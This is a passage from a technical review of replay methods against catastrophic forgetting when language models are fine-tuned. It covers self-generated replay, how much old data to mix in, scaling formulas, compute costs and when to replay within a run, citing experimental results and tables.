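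Replay still helped the Qwen model, but its loss on the proxy text was a poor guide to its skills. One method picked replay examples by how much the model's loss on them had risen. After training on German, this method left the proxy loss slightly lower than a fixed 17% replay share did. But accuracy on reasoning and mathematics fell by about 6 points, more than with the fixed share but less than the 10 points lost without replay. Thede and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the small difference in loss means little. The method's weaker protection of reasoning is more noteworthy, and a developer who watched only the proxy loss would have missed it.

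### Text the model writes itself

Self-generated replay needs only the old model and some computing time before fine-tuning starts. Sun, Ho and Lee (2019), in *LAMOL*, were among the first to use it in a language model. They trained the smallest version of GPT-2 on several tasks in turn. The model learned both to answer each task's questions and to write complete examples of the task, with a passage, a question and an answer, when given a special marker. Before each new task, they had the model write examples of the earlier ones and mixed these into the training data.

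Plain fine-tuning on three tasks ended with a score of 39.3, averaged over all six possible task orders. Adding generated examples equal to 20% of the new task's data raised this to 79.7. The same number of stored real examples gave 81.0, and training on all the tasks at once gave 81.5.

A weakness of the method is that it replays early tasks less and less as tasks accumulate, because the generated text reproduces the mix of data from the previous round. If generated text amounts to 1% of each new task's data, examples of the first task make up about 1% of the data during the second task but only about 0.01% during the third. Sun and colleagues countered this by giving each task its own marker, which let them generate equal numbers of examples from each.

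The survey *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) concluded from results like these that generated replay can never outperform replay of real examples. Later work contradicts this. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on five tasks in turn. Before each new task, they showed the original base model two examples of an earlier task and had it write more. The latest version of the model then rewrote the answers, and the researchers replayed a varied selection of these examples.

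This method reached an average score of 52.2, compared with 50.3 with the same number of real examples, 19.0 without replay and 53.1 for training on everything at once. Huang and colleagues also tried real questions with answers generated by the latest model, and these also beat the real answers, so the benefit seems to come from the answers. A human-written answer may be correct and still differ from what the model would have generated, so training on it changes the model. The method still needs a few demonstrations. Huang and colleagues used 1% of the earlier data, and other examples from the same tasks worked almost as well.

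Marek and colleagues wanted to do without examples. A chat model usually learns to write only the assistant's side of a conversation, so it may not be able to produce realistic user questions. So before the Verilog training, they gave Llama only the start token, the marker that opens every document in pretraining, and let it continue. The samples they print begin like a report on a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program. Although the model had gone through post-training, it produced text that looked like its pretraining data. With the KL loss, this text protected the model as well as the OLMo data did.

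However, they measured forgetting only on multiple-choice benchmarks, and a chat model can do well on these even if it has become a worse assistant. Riemer and colleagues also tried generated replay but dropped it because the samples varied too little to make a meaningful difference. They don't say how they prompted the model.

Shi and colleagues compared the sources more directly. They taught three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters new facts about engineering or biomedicine, using 9,600 questions with short answers. Without replay, the models learned to answer briefly. Their typical response on an instruction-following test shrank from 190 words to 20, and one model answered a request for a letter with a single sentence. Scores fell by an average of 35 points on four benchmarks that require a written answer. They hardly moved on MMLU, which the researchers scored from the probabilities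 of the listed options, so multiple-choice tests alone would have shown almost none of this damage.

To prevent this damage, Shi and colleagues first had each model answer 9,600 general instructions in mathematics, code, translation and other tasks. They then replayed these answers alongside the new facts, one for one, and compared the result with other kinds of replay. The table shows averages over the three models and two subjects. "Average drop" is the average fall in score across five general benchmarks, and "facts learned" is the rise in the percentage of new questions answered correctly.

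| Text on which the replay loss acts | Loss | Average drop | Facts learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| The new answers themselves | KL | 20.6 | 14.0 |
| Samples from a bare start token | KL | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| A public dataset's answers to general instructions | Next token | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| The model's own answers to the same instructions | Next token | 3.1 | 15.0 |
| The model's own answers to the same instructions | KL | 2.4 | 15.5 |

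Shi and colleagues compared two kinds of replay data, using the same loss and the same number of replayed tokens. Text the model generated from only a start token prevented about two thirds of the damage, while its answers to instructions prevented over 90%. A KL penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour only in the contexts where the developer applies it, and protects other contexts only to the extent that they rely on the same weights. The start-token samples are loose web-style text, which is very different from a conversation with a user. The comparison somewhat favours the instruction prompts, because they resemble the benchmarks. The prompts did not cover safety behaviour, and Shi and colleagues did not test it.

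The dataset's answers, a kind of proxy data, did more than twice as much damage as the model's own answers to the same questions. They lowered SmolLM3's MMLU score by 18.2 points in one subject and 12.3 in the other, while no other method lowered any model's score by more than 4.6. With the model's own answers, the choice of loss made little difference. Each update averaged over roughly 11,000 replayed tokens, so most of the extra noise in the next-token gradient probably cancelled out. A developer who replays the model's own answers in large batches can therefore avoid running the old model during training.

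The weak result for a KL penalty on the new answers contrasts with that of Riemer and colleagues, who nearly eliminated forgetting with a similar penalty. They trained small adapters on writing styles, while Shi and colleagues trained whole models on facts. The answers in Shi and colleagues' study were about 30 tokens long, so the penalty applied to only a tenth as many positions. The two studies also used different directions of the KL divergence, and neither separates the effects of these differences.

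Placing the penalty on the new data has a more basic drawback, because the two losses then push the model toward different next tokens. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a news dataset with such a penalty. With a weight of 0.1, the model learned about as much as it did without the penalty, but with weights of 0.3 or more it learned substantially less.

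Self-generated text also gives the most protection to the skills it covers, so it helps to cover a wide range of tasks. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to judge the stance of Chinese texts, and tested it on four older tasks that they never replayed. Average accuracy on these tasks fell by 4.3 points without replay and by 4.0 when they replayed one other task. When they replayed four other tasks, it rose by about the same amount with real examples (0.9 points) as with examples the old model had written (1.1 points). The model gained about 28 points on the new task in every case.

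### Replay and the learning rate

A developer without any old data might lower the learning rate instead. Marek and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning 6-million-parameter English models on Spanish until every run reached the same Spanish loss. Lower rates preserved more English but took proportionally more steps, so a tenth of the rate needed ten times as many. Below a certain rate, lowering it further didn't help.

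Replay let them keep the higher learning rate. They mixed English and Spanish in each batch and used the next-token loss on both, which is the fastest arrangement because it requires only one model. The models reached the Spanish target much sooner than at a low learning rate, without the heavy loss of English that a high rate otherwise causes. The replayed text adds computation to every step, but training took so many fewer steps that it used less computation overall.

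Marek and colleagues showed this only for very small models and for a long run towards a fixed target. In a short run, a high learning rate may have no advantage to preserve. When Cho and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,024 examples without replay, a learning rate of 0.0000001 raised the score on the new task by 12 points and kept 97% of the old answers that had been correct. A rate a hundred times higher lowered the new-task score by 2 points and kept only 33% of those answers. In such a case, lowering the rate doesn't hurt the new task, so it is worth trying before anyone collects data to replay.

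## How much old data is needed

Recommended amounts of replay range from 1% of the training mixture to more than 90%. Some of this variation arises because papers define the percentage differently. The rest reflects real differences in how much replay is needed, because long training on very different text does more damage than short training on similar text. Nearly all the experiments that vary the amount of replay mix in the old data from the start, so they test prevention rather than repair.

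### Share, tokens and distinct examples

Suppose a firm has 10 million tokens of its own documents and trains on them three times, with a replay share of 10%. The number of replayed tokens is

R = Tρ/(1 − ρ),

where T is the number of target tokens the model trains on, here 30 million, so R is 3.3 million. If the firm's collection of general text holds only 1 million tokens, the model sees each of them about three times. If it holds 100 million, the model sees 3.3 million different tokens once each. The share and the total are the same in both cases, but the variety is not.

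The replay share also depends on the unit used to measure it. In Jupiter-N's training data, the share was about twice as high by examples as by tokens. The gap between measures can be much wider when the loss on new examples applies only to their answers. For instance, if each new example has a 198-token question and a two-token answer, mixing nine of them with 200 tokens of replayed web text gives a replay share of 10% by length. But the new examples contribute only 18 tokens to the loss, while all 200 tokens of web text count, so replay makes up 92% of the tokens in the loss.

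Few experiments vary one of these quantities while holding the others fixed. *SuRe* (2025) kept a store of 300 old examples and changed only how often the model trained on them. With randomly chosen examples, final accuracy fell from 71.0% at one old example for every two new ones to 66.3% at one for every 16. Most of that drop came between one for every eight (an 11% share) and one for every 16 (6%).

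*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that the share of old data made almost no difference when it trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a series of algorithmic tasks with reinforcement learning. The final average score was between 63.2% and 64.5% at shares of 5%, 20% and 50%, compared with 49.9% without replay. However, scores on earlier tasks rose slightly even without replay, so most of replay's benefit must have come from learning the tasks better in the first place.

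A small set of replayed examples can work nearly as well as a much larger one. In *Information Association for Language Model Updating by Mitigating LM-Logical Discrepancy* (2023), 240 replayed examples preserved a model's past knowledge nearly as well as 14,400, even though none of the 240 overlapped with the test questions. Variety still helps when the total amount of replay is fixed. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026), Wang, Shang and colleagues replayed either one biography of every fictional person a model had learned about or two biographies of half of them. The number of replayed tokens was similar, but the model forgot noticeably less when the replay covered everyone. Forgetting also depends on which examples are replayed. Using 59 replayed examples, Cho and colleagues measured 5.0% forgetting on tasks they never replayed with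 random replay, and 3.5% when the model wrote the examples from a bank of tasks, though the model also improved less on the new task.

### What replay costs

If a developer keeps all the target data and the same batch size, a replay share of ρ multiplies the number of training steps by

1/(1 − ρ).

Replayed text that makes up 1% of the training data lengthens the run by 1%. A 10% share adds 11%, a 30% share adds 43%, and a 50% share doubles the length. Distillation takes a little more computation because the old model also has to process the replayed text. Running a model takes about a third as much computation as training it on the same text, so at a 10% share the extra computation rises from 11% to about 15%.

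The alternative is to fix the length of the run and give up some target data. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, call this compute-equivalent replay. In a run of 100 billion tokens, a 5% replay share leaves 95 billion tokens of new data. The two conventions hardly differ at small shares, but at 50%, extending the run doubles the computation, while fixing its length halves the new data, so it matters which one a study used.

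Weight averaging is an alternative to replay that needs no old data. In *Forget About It*, Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025) periodically averaged a model's weights with those it had before the current task. After four text-classification tasks, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 78.4% on average with this method, 78.8% with 10% replay, and 79.8% with both. Averaging alone took 12% less time than replay. It also outperformed replay on a 14-billion-parameter model, but replay sometimes did better on smaller models.

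### The 1% result

The best-known recommendation comes from Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They pretrained five GPT-2-style models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on general web text, then fine-tuned each on 12 kinds of text, including scientific papers, emails, court opinions, computer code and mathematics problems. For each kind they tried five amounts of target data, from 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and five replay shares (0, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 5%), for a total of 1,500 runs. From each run they took the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out target text and measured its loss on the pretraining text.

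One formula describes the results:

L_after = L_before + A D^β / [(1 + Bρ)N]^α + E.

L_before and L_after are the losses on pretraining text before and after fine-tuning, D is the number of distinct target tokens, N is the number of parameters, and ρ is the replay share. A, B, E, α and β are positive constants that Bethune and colleagues fitted separately for each kind of text. More target data increases the damage, and a larger model reduces it. Replay has the same effect as making the model 1 + Bρ times larger, and since B lies between 263 and 9,135, even a tiny share has a large effect. E is a rise in loss of about 0.05 that no amount of replay removes. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which is higher during fine-tuning than at the end of pretraining.

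For code from GitHub, A = 85, B = 1,512, E = 0.05, α = 0.61 and β = 0.33. Without replay, a model with 109 million parameters and 30 million target tokens should see its loss rise by

85 × 30,000,000^0.33 / 109,000,000^0.61 + 0.05 = 0.31 + 0.05 = 0.36.

With 1% replay, 1 + Bρ is 16.1. Raising this to the power 0.61 gives about 5.5. Dividing the first part by 5.5 makes the predicted rise 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11. This means the model typically assigns the correct next token about 10% less probability than before, compared with about 30% less without replay.

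The same calculation for other shares and two other kinds of text gives these predicted rises in loss:

| Replay share | Wikipedia | GitHub code | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 0.1% | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Without replay, fine-tuning on the mathematics problems does about seven times as much damage as fine-tuning on Wikipedia, which resembles the pretraining text. With 1% replay, the damage is almost the same for both. So 1% replay prevents a lot of damage when the target data is unlike the pretraining text, but makes little difference when fine-tuning would have done hardly any damage anyway.

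The formula's average error is 0.49% of the loss, or about 0.015 for a model with a loss of 3. This is tiny compared with the effect of the first 1% of replay, but not compared with the difference between the last two rows.

Replay barely affected how well the models learned the target text, though it helped slightly in some runs with scarce data. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) focuses on this benefit.

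A 1% share also needs very little old text. In one run, the best checkpoint came after about 1,800 steps, when the model had seen roughly 600,000 replayed tokens. Bethune and colleagues restricted the smallest model to a limited pool of old text. A very small pool was enough when there was little target data, but with a lot of target data the run lasted longer, so the model repeated a small pool many times, overfitted to it, and got worse on the rest of the pretraining text.

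"Forgetting" in this study means only a higher average loss on web text. A chat model's refusal can depend on the first few words of its answer, so the model could stop refusing with almost no change in that average. A 1% share of replayed web text also contains few examples of refusing or following instructions. Bethune and colleagues tested no chat models, and the chat models of Shi and colleagues still suffered about a third of the damage when they replayed web-style text at a far higher share. Even Sheikh's 6.25% share of well-matched solutions prevented only about half the damage in the harshest stage. Some experiments with safety data mix in around 10%.

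### Longer runs on more distant data

Continued pretraining can involve thousands of times more new text than fine-tuning, and 1% old data is then less effective. Ibrahim and colleagues pretrained a model with 405 million parameters on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English collection, reaching a loss of 2.17 on the Pile. They then trained it further on either 300 billion tokens of a newer English collection or 200 billion tokens of German web text, keeping the length of each run fixed.

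| Replay share | Pile loss after new English text | Pile loss after German text | Loss on German |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.44 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | – | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.24 | 1.22 |

In the German run, 1% replay amounted to 2 billion tokens, over 3,000 times as many as in Bethune and colleagues' example, but prevented only about half of the rise in loss. The Pile loss ended 0.66 above its starting point, compared with 0.09 after the new English text. Ibrahim and colleagues settled on 5% replay for English and 25% for German. With these shares, the average loss on old and new text was within 0.02 of the loss of a model trained from scratch on both.

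Wang and colleagues suggest why longer runs need more replay. In their simplified one-layer model, training eventually makes the predictions match the frequencies in the training mixture, whatever the model knew before. At that point, the replay share determines how much of the old knowledge survives. A short run may stop long before then. Real language models are much more complicated, but this explanation is consistent with their need for more replay in longer runs.

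Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, examined whether replay is worth the extra computation. They trained models with 99 million to 6 billion parameters on English, then French, then German, with 100 billion tokens of each. They added old data without removing any new data, so making replay 25% of the training mix increased the computation per new token by a third, and making it 50% doubled it. The 1-billion-parameter model finished with an English loss of 3.70 without replay, 2.78 with 25% and 2.50 with 50%. Across the four model sizes, going from no replay to 25% lowered the English loss by 0.67 to 0.92. Going from 25% to 50% added twice as much computation as the first increase but lowered the loss by only a further 0.13 to 0.43.

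Abbes and colleagues conclude that 25% replay is a better use of computation than a larger model, but that increasing replay from 25% to 50% is not. The first conclusion depends on comparing models of different sizes, and the 6-billion-parameter model's losses are surprisingly low (2.00 without replay, against 3.70 for the next size down). The finding that additional replay brings diminishing returns within each model size is more convincing.

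Large models can still need more than 10% old data. When Thede and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model on legal text with a fixed 10% share of old data, its loss on general text still rose by 0.125 and its scores on general tasks fell by 6.7 points. On German text, their method for adjusting the share during training ended up using 24%.

The highest shares of old data come from projects with a different aim. In *Reuse, Don't Retrain*, Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues (2024) wanted to improve a finished 15-billion-parameter model in general, so they trained it on another 300 billion tokens, mostly from its original sources. They added new question-and-answer data with a weight of 10%. In a better version, they added it only for the last 50 billion tokens, which made it less than 2% of the whole run. The average score on four benchmarks rose from 48.9 to 54.3, compared with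 51.5 for old data alone. Using more than 90% old data makes sense because they wanted the model to learn more from that data, but it is little guide to the minimum needed to prevent forgetting.

### Data size, learning rate and model size

Bethune and colleagues' formula roughly estimates how the replay share should grow with the amount of target data. For GitHub code, ten times as much target data multiplies the damage, apart from the constant E, by 10^0.33, or about 2.1. To cancel this, 1 + Bρ has to grow by a factor of 10^(0.33/0.61), or about 3.5, so the replay share has to rise from 1% to about 3.6%. The number of replayed tokens grows much more, because the run is also longer.

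The amount of old data needed also depends on the learning rate. Ibrahim and colleagues had to raise the rate again after pretraining for their models to learn the new text well, and higher peak rates led to more forgetting. A share of old data that is enough at one learning rate can therefore be too small at a higher one. By contrast, Marek and colleagues found that small models pretrained at a high learning rate forgot less when they later learned Spanish.

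Larger models tend to forget less, but it is unclear how much less. According to the GitHub formula, a model ten times larger has about a quarter of the damage. Ibrahim and colleagues found a much weaker effect on their newer English text. Without replay, the Pile loss rose by 0.27 in the 405-million-parameter model and by 0.23 in the 10-billion-parameter model. With 5% replay, it rose by 0.06 and 0.04. Harmon and colleagues also found that size made only a marginal difference in models that had gone through continued pretraining on one domain. A large model may therefore still need replay.

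### Matching the data to the ability

The type of old data can matter more than the amount. *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (Spiegelhalter, Franke and Hutter, 2025) trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model SmolLM2 on bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles such as working out which room somebody is in. The study varied the run length from 10 million to 1 billion tokens and the share of replayed educational web text from 5% to 25%. On eight general benchmarks, 5% to 10% was enough, and more replay brought no meaningful benefit. The study didn't test shares below 5%, so 1% might have been enough too.

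The exception was GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, on which the model needed more than 80% replay to keep its score. One model trained with 40% replay was asked how many screws were left over after building four tables, each with four legs and two screws per leg. It multiplied four by four and left out the two screws per leg. Spiegelhalter and colleagues checked for formatting errors and found none, so the lower score probably reflected a real loss of skill. They suspected that the web text contained too little mathematics, since SmolLM2's developers had added extra mathematics to the original training data.

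They tested this by making 15% of the replayed data mathematics problems, at total replay shares from 5% to 25%, and the damage disappeared. At the lowest share, the mathematics problems were only 0.75% of all training tokens. The scores also rose well above their starting point, so the model was learning new mathematics as well as keeping what it had. Even so, a little relevant data clearly worked better than a large amount of general text.

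### Choosing a share

No published percentage is safe to copy, but a few short runs can narrow the choice.

1. List the abilities to keep, with a test and an acceptable drop for each. For a chat model, include written answers, refusals of harmful requests and responses to harmless requests that resemble them.
2. Collect old data that covers every ability on the list, with enough distinct examples that the full run won't repeat them many times.
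3. Fine-tune on about a tenth of the target data with replay shares of 0, 1%, 5% and 10%, using the loss and peak learning rate planned for the full run. Add 25% if the target data is in a new language or runs to billions of tokens. Repeat at least one run with a different random seed to see how much the scores vary by chance.
4. Choose the smallest share that keeps every drop within its limit. If only one ability fails, add data for that ability before raising the whole share.
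5. Use that share for the full run, and repeat the tests at several checkpoints.

The four short runs together use about 42% as much compute as one full run without replay. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend such short comparisons because differences between shares appear very early in training. Using smaller models can reduce the compute further. Bethune and colleagues fitted their formula to models with up to 334 million parameters, trained on up to 3 million target tokens. It predicted the pretraining loss of larger models trained on more data with an average error of 0.83%. The biggest of the small runs took under half an hour on four GPUs, while the largest model needed up to seven hours on eight.

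But a short run will usually underestimate the damage. By the GitHub formula, training on a tenth of the target data causes about half as much forgetting, again ignoring the constant E. If a share barely passes in the short runs, the next larger share is the better choice for the full run.

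## When to replay within a fine-tuning run

The replay share sets how much old data a run contains, and the developer separately chooses where in the run to put it. They can spread the same old examples evenly, save them for the end, or hold them back until the loss on old data starts to rise.

There are reasons for and against waiting to replay familiar data. By the algebra of a single training step, replay does little until there is damage to undo. Later training on new data can also wipe out an early correction, but not one made at the very end. But damage builds up while the developer waits, and a late correction has fewer steps to work. The experiments in this section all test prevention.

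### The same old examples, early or late

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of timing in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*. They trained adapters on two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Mistral and Qwen 2.5, to label the sentiment of a text with a code. Each run had 128 updates and used 2,048 new examples and 228 old ones, so old examples made up 10% of the data. The old examples covered things the model could already do, such as arithmetic or answering in a set format. Both sets of examples kept the same order in every run. The schedules differed only in whether the old examples were spread evenly, concentrated early, or concentrated late. Each schedule was run with eight random seeds.

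Final accuracy hardly differed between schedules. Qwen answered every old test question correctly under all three, while Mistral scored 98.4% with even replay and 97.8% with late replay. Mistral's gap is one answer, 181 correct against 180 over eight runs of a 23-question test. In comparable runs without replay, Mistral kept about 5%.

Loss during the run did depend on when replay happened. Averaged over the whole run, Mistral's loss on old data was 0.55 below its starting value with even replay and 0.05 above it with late replay. Qwen's average was 0.25 higher with late replay than with even replay. Early replay lowered the average compared with even replay, by 0.03 for Mistral and 0.05 for Qwen. But only five of the eight Mistral runs with early replay passed all the preset checks on old and new tasks, while all eight with even replay did.

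On this evidence, a developer who will use only the final checkpoint has little reason to prefer one schedule over another. A developer who might stop early, or choose among several checkpoints, shouldn't save the replay for the end. In related runs with replay spread evenly, Mistral scored 91% on the old questions at update 16 and 95% at update 64. A method that restricted the gradients instead of replaying data reached the same final score, but fell to 30% at update 16 first.

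The test may also have been too easy to distinguish the schedules. In those related runs, with replay spread evenly through training, Mistral scored 98% on the 23 questions but only 74% on 120 others, where the whole answer had to match exactly. Those 120 questions might have revealed a difference between early and late replay.

*Teaching a Moving Student* (2026) also compares early with late replay, while distilling one reasoning model into another. The replayed data are answers the student model generated before distillation. Late replay improved average accuracy at response limits of both 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, compared with runs of equal length without replay. Early replay improved accuracy at the longer limit but lowered it at the shorter one. These results favour late replay, but the benchmarks tested how well the student learned to reason and did not measure forgetting.

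### Replaying when forgetting appears

Thede and colleagues let the model's own losses decide the timing. In their method, Replay on Demand, old and new text compete for places in each batch of a continued-pretraining run:

1. Train a copy of the original model on the new text alone until it stops improving. This specialist forgets a lot, but its loss on a new passage shows roughly how low the loss on that passage can go.
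2. Record the specialist's loss on every new passage and the original model's loss on every old passage.
3. At each training step, draw twice as many candidates as the batch can hold, half of them new and half old, and compute the current model's loss on each.
4. Score each candidate by how far its loss is above the recorded one:

   new passage: score = current loss − specialist's loss

   old passage: score = current loss − original model's loss

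5. Train on the highest scorers from either group, using the ordinary next-token loss.

The score of a new passage therefore measures what the model still has to learn, and the score of an old one measures what it has forgotten. Suppose a batch has room for four passages. Partway through a run, the eight candidates might look like this:

| Candidate | Current loss | Recorded loss | Score | Chosen |
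|---|---|---|---|---|
| New 1 | 1.60 | 1.10 | 0.50 | yes |
| New 2 | 1.30 | 1.05 | 0.25 | yes |
| New 3 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | yes |
| New 4 | 2.40 | 2.35 | 0.05 | no |
| Old 1 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.30 | yes |
| Old 2 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.08 | no |
| Old 3 | 2.10 | 2.08 | 0.02 | no |
| Old 4 | 0.80 | 0.82 | −0.02 | no |

The batch has three new passages and one old one, so the replay share is 25%. New 4 has the highest loss but is left out, because even the specialist predicts it badly and more training on it would help little. Old 3 is also hard to predict, but it was just as hard before the run began.

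At the first step, the current model is the original model, so every old passage scores zero and new text fills the batch. The replay share then rises because forgetting raises the old scores and learning lowers the new ones. If the four new scores in the table fell by half while the old ones stayed the same, Old 2 would displace New 3 and the share would reach 50%, even though the model had forgotten nothing more. In the actual runs, the share reached 19% to 32% towards the end. It also jumped when the run began another pass through the new text, because the model had already learned those passages.

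The method also changes which old passages the model trains on. When a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model trained on German, the kinds of text on which its performance dropped most without replay appeared up to 2.1 times as often as they would have by chance. Mathematics textbooks, which the model retained well, appeared less often.

The main baseline replays data at a fixed share and uses the same number of training tokens. Lower is better in the last three columns. The rise in general loss is measured on held-out pretraining text, and the drop in task accuracy is averaged over four groups of abilities.

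| New text | Replay | Loss on new text | Rise in general loss | Drop in task accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | None | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 |
| Legal | Fixed 10% | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 |
| Legal | Fixed 20% | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 |
| Legal | On demand (average 21%) | 0.967 | 0.071 | 4.9 |
| German | None | 1.793 | 0.407 | 9.6 |
| German | Fixed 17% | 1.810 | 0.122 | 6.7 |
| German | Fixed 32% | 1.813 | 0.077 | 4.9 |
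| German | On demand (average 24%) | 1.788 | 0.073 | 5.0 |

Thede and colleagues emphasise the comparison between replay on demand and a fixed 10% share on legal text. When the models learned the legal text equally well, replay on demand cut the rise in general loss by 43%, from 0.125 to 0.071, and the drop in task accuracy from 6.7 to 4.9 points. But it used about twice as much replay, and doubling the fixed share to 20% achieves about four fifths of the improvement in loss and two thirds of the improvement in task accuracy. The German result is more impressive, because replay on demand protected the model as well as a fixed 32% share while using less replay, and the model learned more German.

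A further experiment kept the average replay share the same and added the parts of the method one at a time. Choosing the old passages by score instead of at random made little difference. Also choosing the new passages by score helped the model learn the new text. Forgetting fell substantially only when old and new passages competed for the same places, so that the replay share could change from step to step. This is decent evidence that the timing of replay matters in a long run, but it doesn't fully isolate timing, because a moving cutoff also changes which passages are selected. Each condition was also run only once.

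Replay may not need to respond to the model's own forgetting, however. Thede and colleagues recorded the sequence of batches chosen while training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on German, then trained a 9-billion-parameter one on the same sequence. The larger model's task accuracy fell by 5.2 points, compared with 6.1 when the batches were chosen using its own losses. The predetermined sequence therefore worked at least as well, though it came from a closely related model.

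Scoring adds about two thirds to the computation of a run, because the method runs the model on twice as much text as it trains on, and running the model takes about a third as much computation as training it on the same text. Training the specialist takes about as much computation as another full run without replay, so the total is roughly 2.7 times that of a run with a fixed share. With that much computation, a developer could try two fixed shares in full, or many more in short trial runs. The extra computation is easier to justify for a very large model, because a smaller one can do the scoring. Batches chosen by the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model also worked for a 35-billion-parameter one, which learned German as well as it did with a fixed 32% share but lost 5.0 points of task accuracy instead of 4.4.

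The advantage shrinks when the developer has only proxy data. If Δ is the total change in the weights since the start, the average score of old text is approximately

g · Δ + ½ Δᵀ H Δ,

where g is the gradient of the loss on that text at the start and H describes how the loss curves. On its own pretraining data, a well-trained model has g close to zero, so moving the weights in almost any direction raises the score. On somebody else's data, g is not zero, and the model can lower the score just by learning to predict that data better. A low score then no longer means that its old abilities are intact.

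The results for Qwen, which had only proxy data, fit this account. On German text, the 9-billion-parameter model lost 6.1 points of task accuracy with 16% replay on demand and 5.2 with a fixed 17% share. The 4-billion-parameter model lost 10.7 points with replay on demand and 9.0 with a fixed share. Replay at a fixed share thus protected these abilities better at nearly equal amounts. Thede and colleagues suggest instead scoring old text by the KL divergence from the original model, which would remove the first term, but they did not try it.

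### Reviewing at widening intervals

Spaced-review methods base their timing on the way people study. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found that people forget new material quickly at first and then more slowly. Flashcard programs therefore show a card again soon after the first study session and leave a longer gap after each successful review.

*FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies such a timetable to a model that learns a series of tasks. It measures time by how far the trained weights move, because a training step can change the model a lot or hardly at all. One model "day" is the total distance the weights move in the first 24 steps of a task. Replay happens after one, two, four, seven and 15 such days. The seven-day review came between about step 140 and step 180, depending on the task.

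One experiment compared several replay schedules that used the same amount of replay, with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and a sequence of 15 text-generation tasks. The last column shows the average drop in scores on earlier tasks after the model had learned them.

| Model days with replay | Final average score | Drop on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 7, 15, … | 42.5 | 2.8 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, … | 42.3 | 2.6 |
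| 1, 4, 9, 16, … | 41.5 | 3.2 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, … | 40.9 | 3.6 |
| 15, 7, 4, 2, 1 (gaps shrink) | 37.2 | 7.8 |

Replaying at widening intervals beat replaying at even intervals by at most 1.6 points, a small difference given that the test covered only one small model and one order of tasks. The penalty for starting replay late was larger. In a related test, replaying only after each new task had finished gave a final score of 40.9 and a drop of 6.9 points.

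This seems to conflict with Ma and colleagues' finding that late replay does no harm to the final result. One possible reason is that their runs taught a single task, while Feng and colleagues' runs taught 15, so damage could accumulate. Feng and colleagues also stored only 2% of each task's 1,000 examples, so a late review had only about 20 examples per task. At every review, they also penalised changes to the weights from their values before the task, and the timing of this penalty could explain part of the difference.

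Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, go further and estimate a memory strength for every stored example. The strength m starts at 1 and shrinks at each step:

m_next = m × exp[−(α + γφ)/S].

Here α is a basic rate of forgetting, φ rises from 0 to 1 with the model's loss on the example, γ sets how strongly φ affects forgetting, and S is the example's stability. With the default values α = 0.01 and γ = 0.2, an example of medium difficulty (φ = 0.5) falls to a strength of 0.33 after ten steps if its stability is 1, but only to 0.58 if its stability is 2. Each review resets the strength to 1 and raises the stability. Weaker examples are more likely to be selected.

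A second rule sets the gaps between reviews. Each gap is the previous one multiplied by 1 + ηe^(−ρk), where k is the number of reviews so far and η and ρ are constants. The share of old data at each review also shrinks during training. MSSR therefore replays most at the start and least at the end, the opposite of Replay on Demand.

To test it, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on general instructions, then school mathematics, then competition mathematics. They compared it with replay at regular intervals and with replay triggered by a fall in accuracy on old tasks. Averaged over the models and three benchmarks, the scores were:

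| Replay | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0 |
| Regular intervals | 51.7 |
| After a fall in accuracy | 52.2 |
| MSSR, timing and amount only | 52.4 |
| MSSR, choice of examples only | 52.4 |
| Full MSSR | 53.2 |

For Qwen, the full MSSR method scored 54.5, compared with 52.8 for replay at regular intervals and 52.1 without replay. It took about 5% more time than regular replay. Replaying only when accuracy fell worked nearly as well as following MSSR's timetable, but it requires frequent testing and starts only after the damage has appeared.

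The timetable accounts for at most 0.7 points of the gain over regular replay, and it changes the amount of old data as well as the timing. A separate test of the intervals also changes both. Gaps of 1, 2, 4, 7 and 15 gave an average accuracy of 78.5%, compared with 76.1% for a constant gap of 3. Over those 29 units of training, the first schedule has five reviews and the second has nine.

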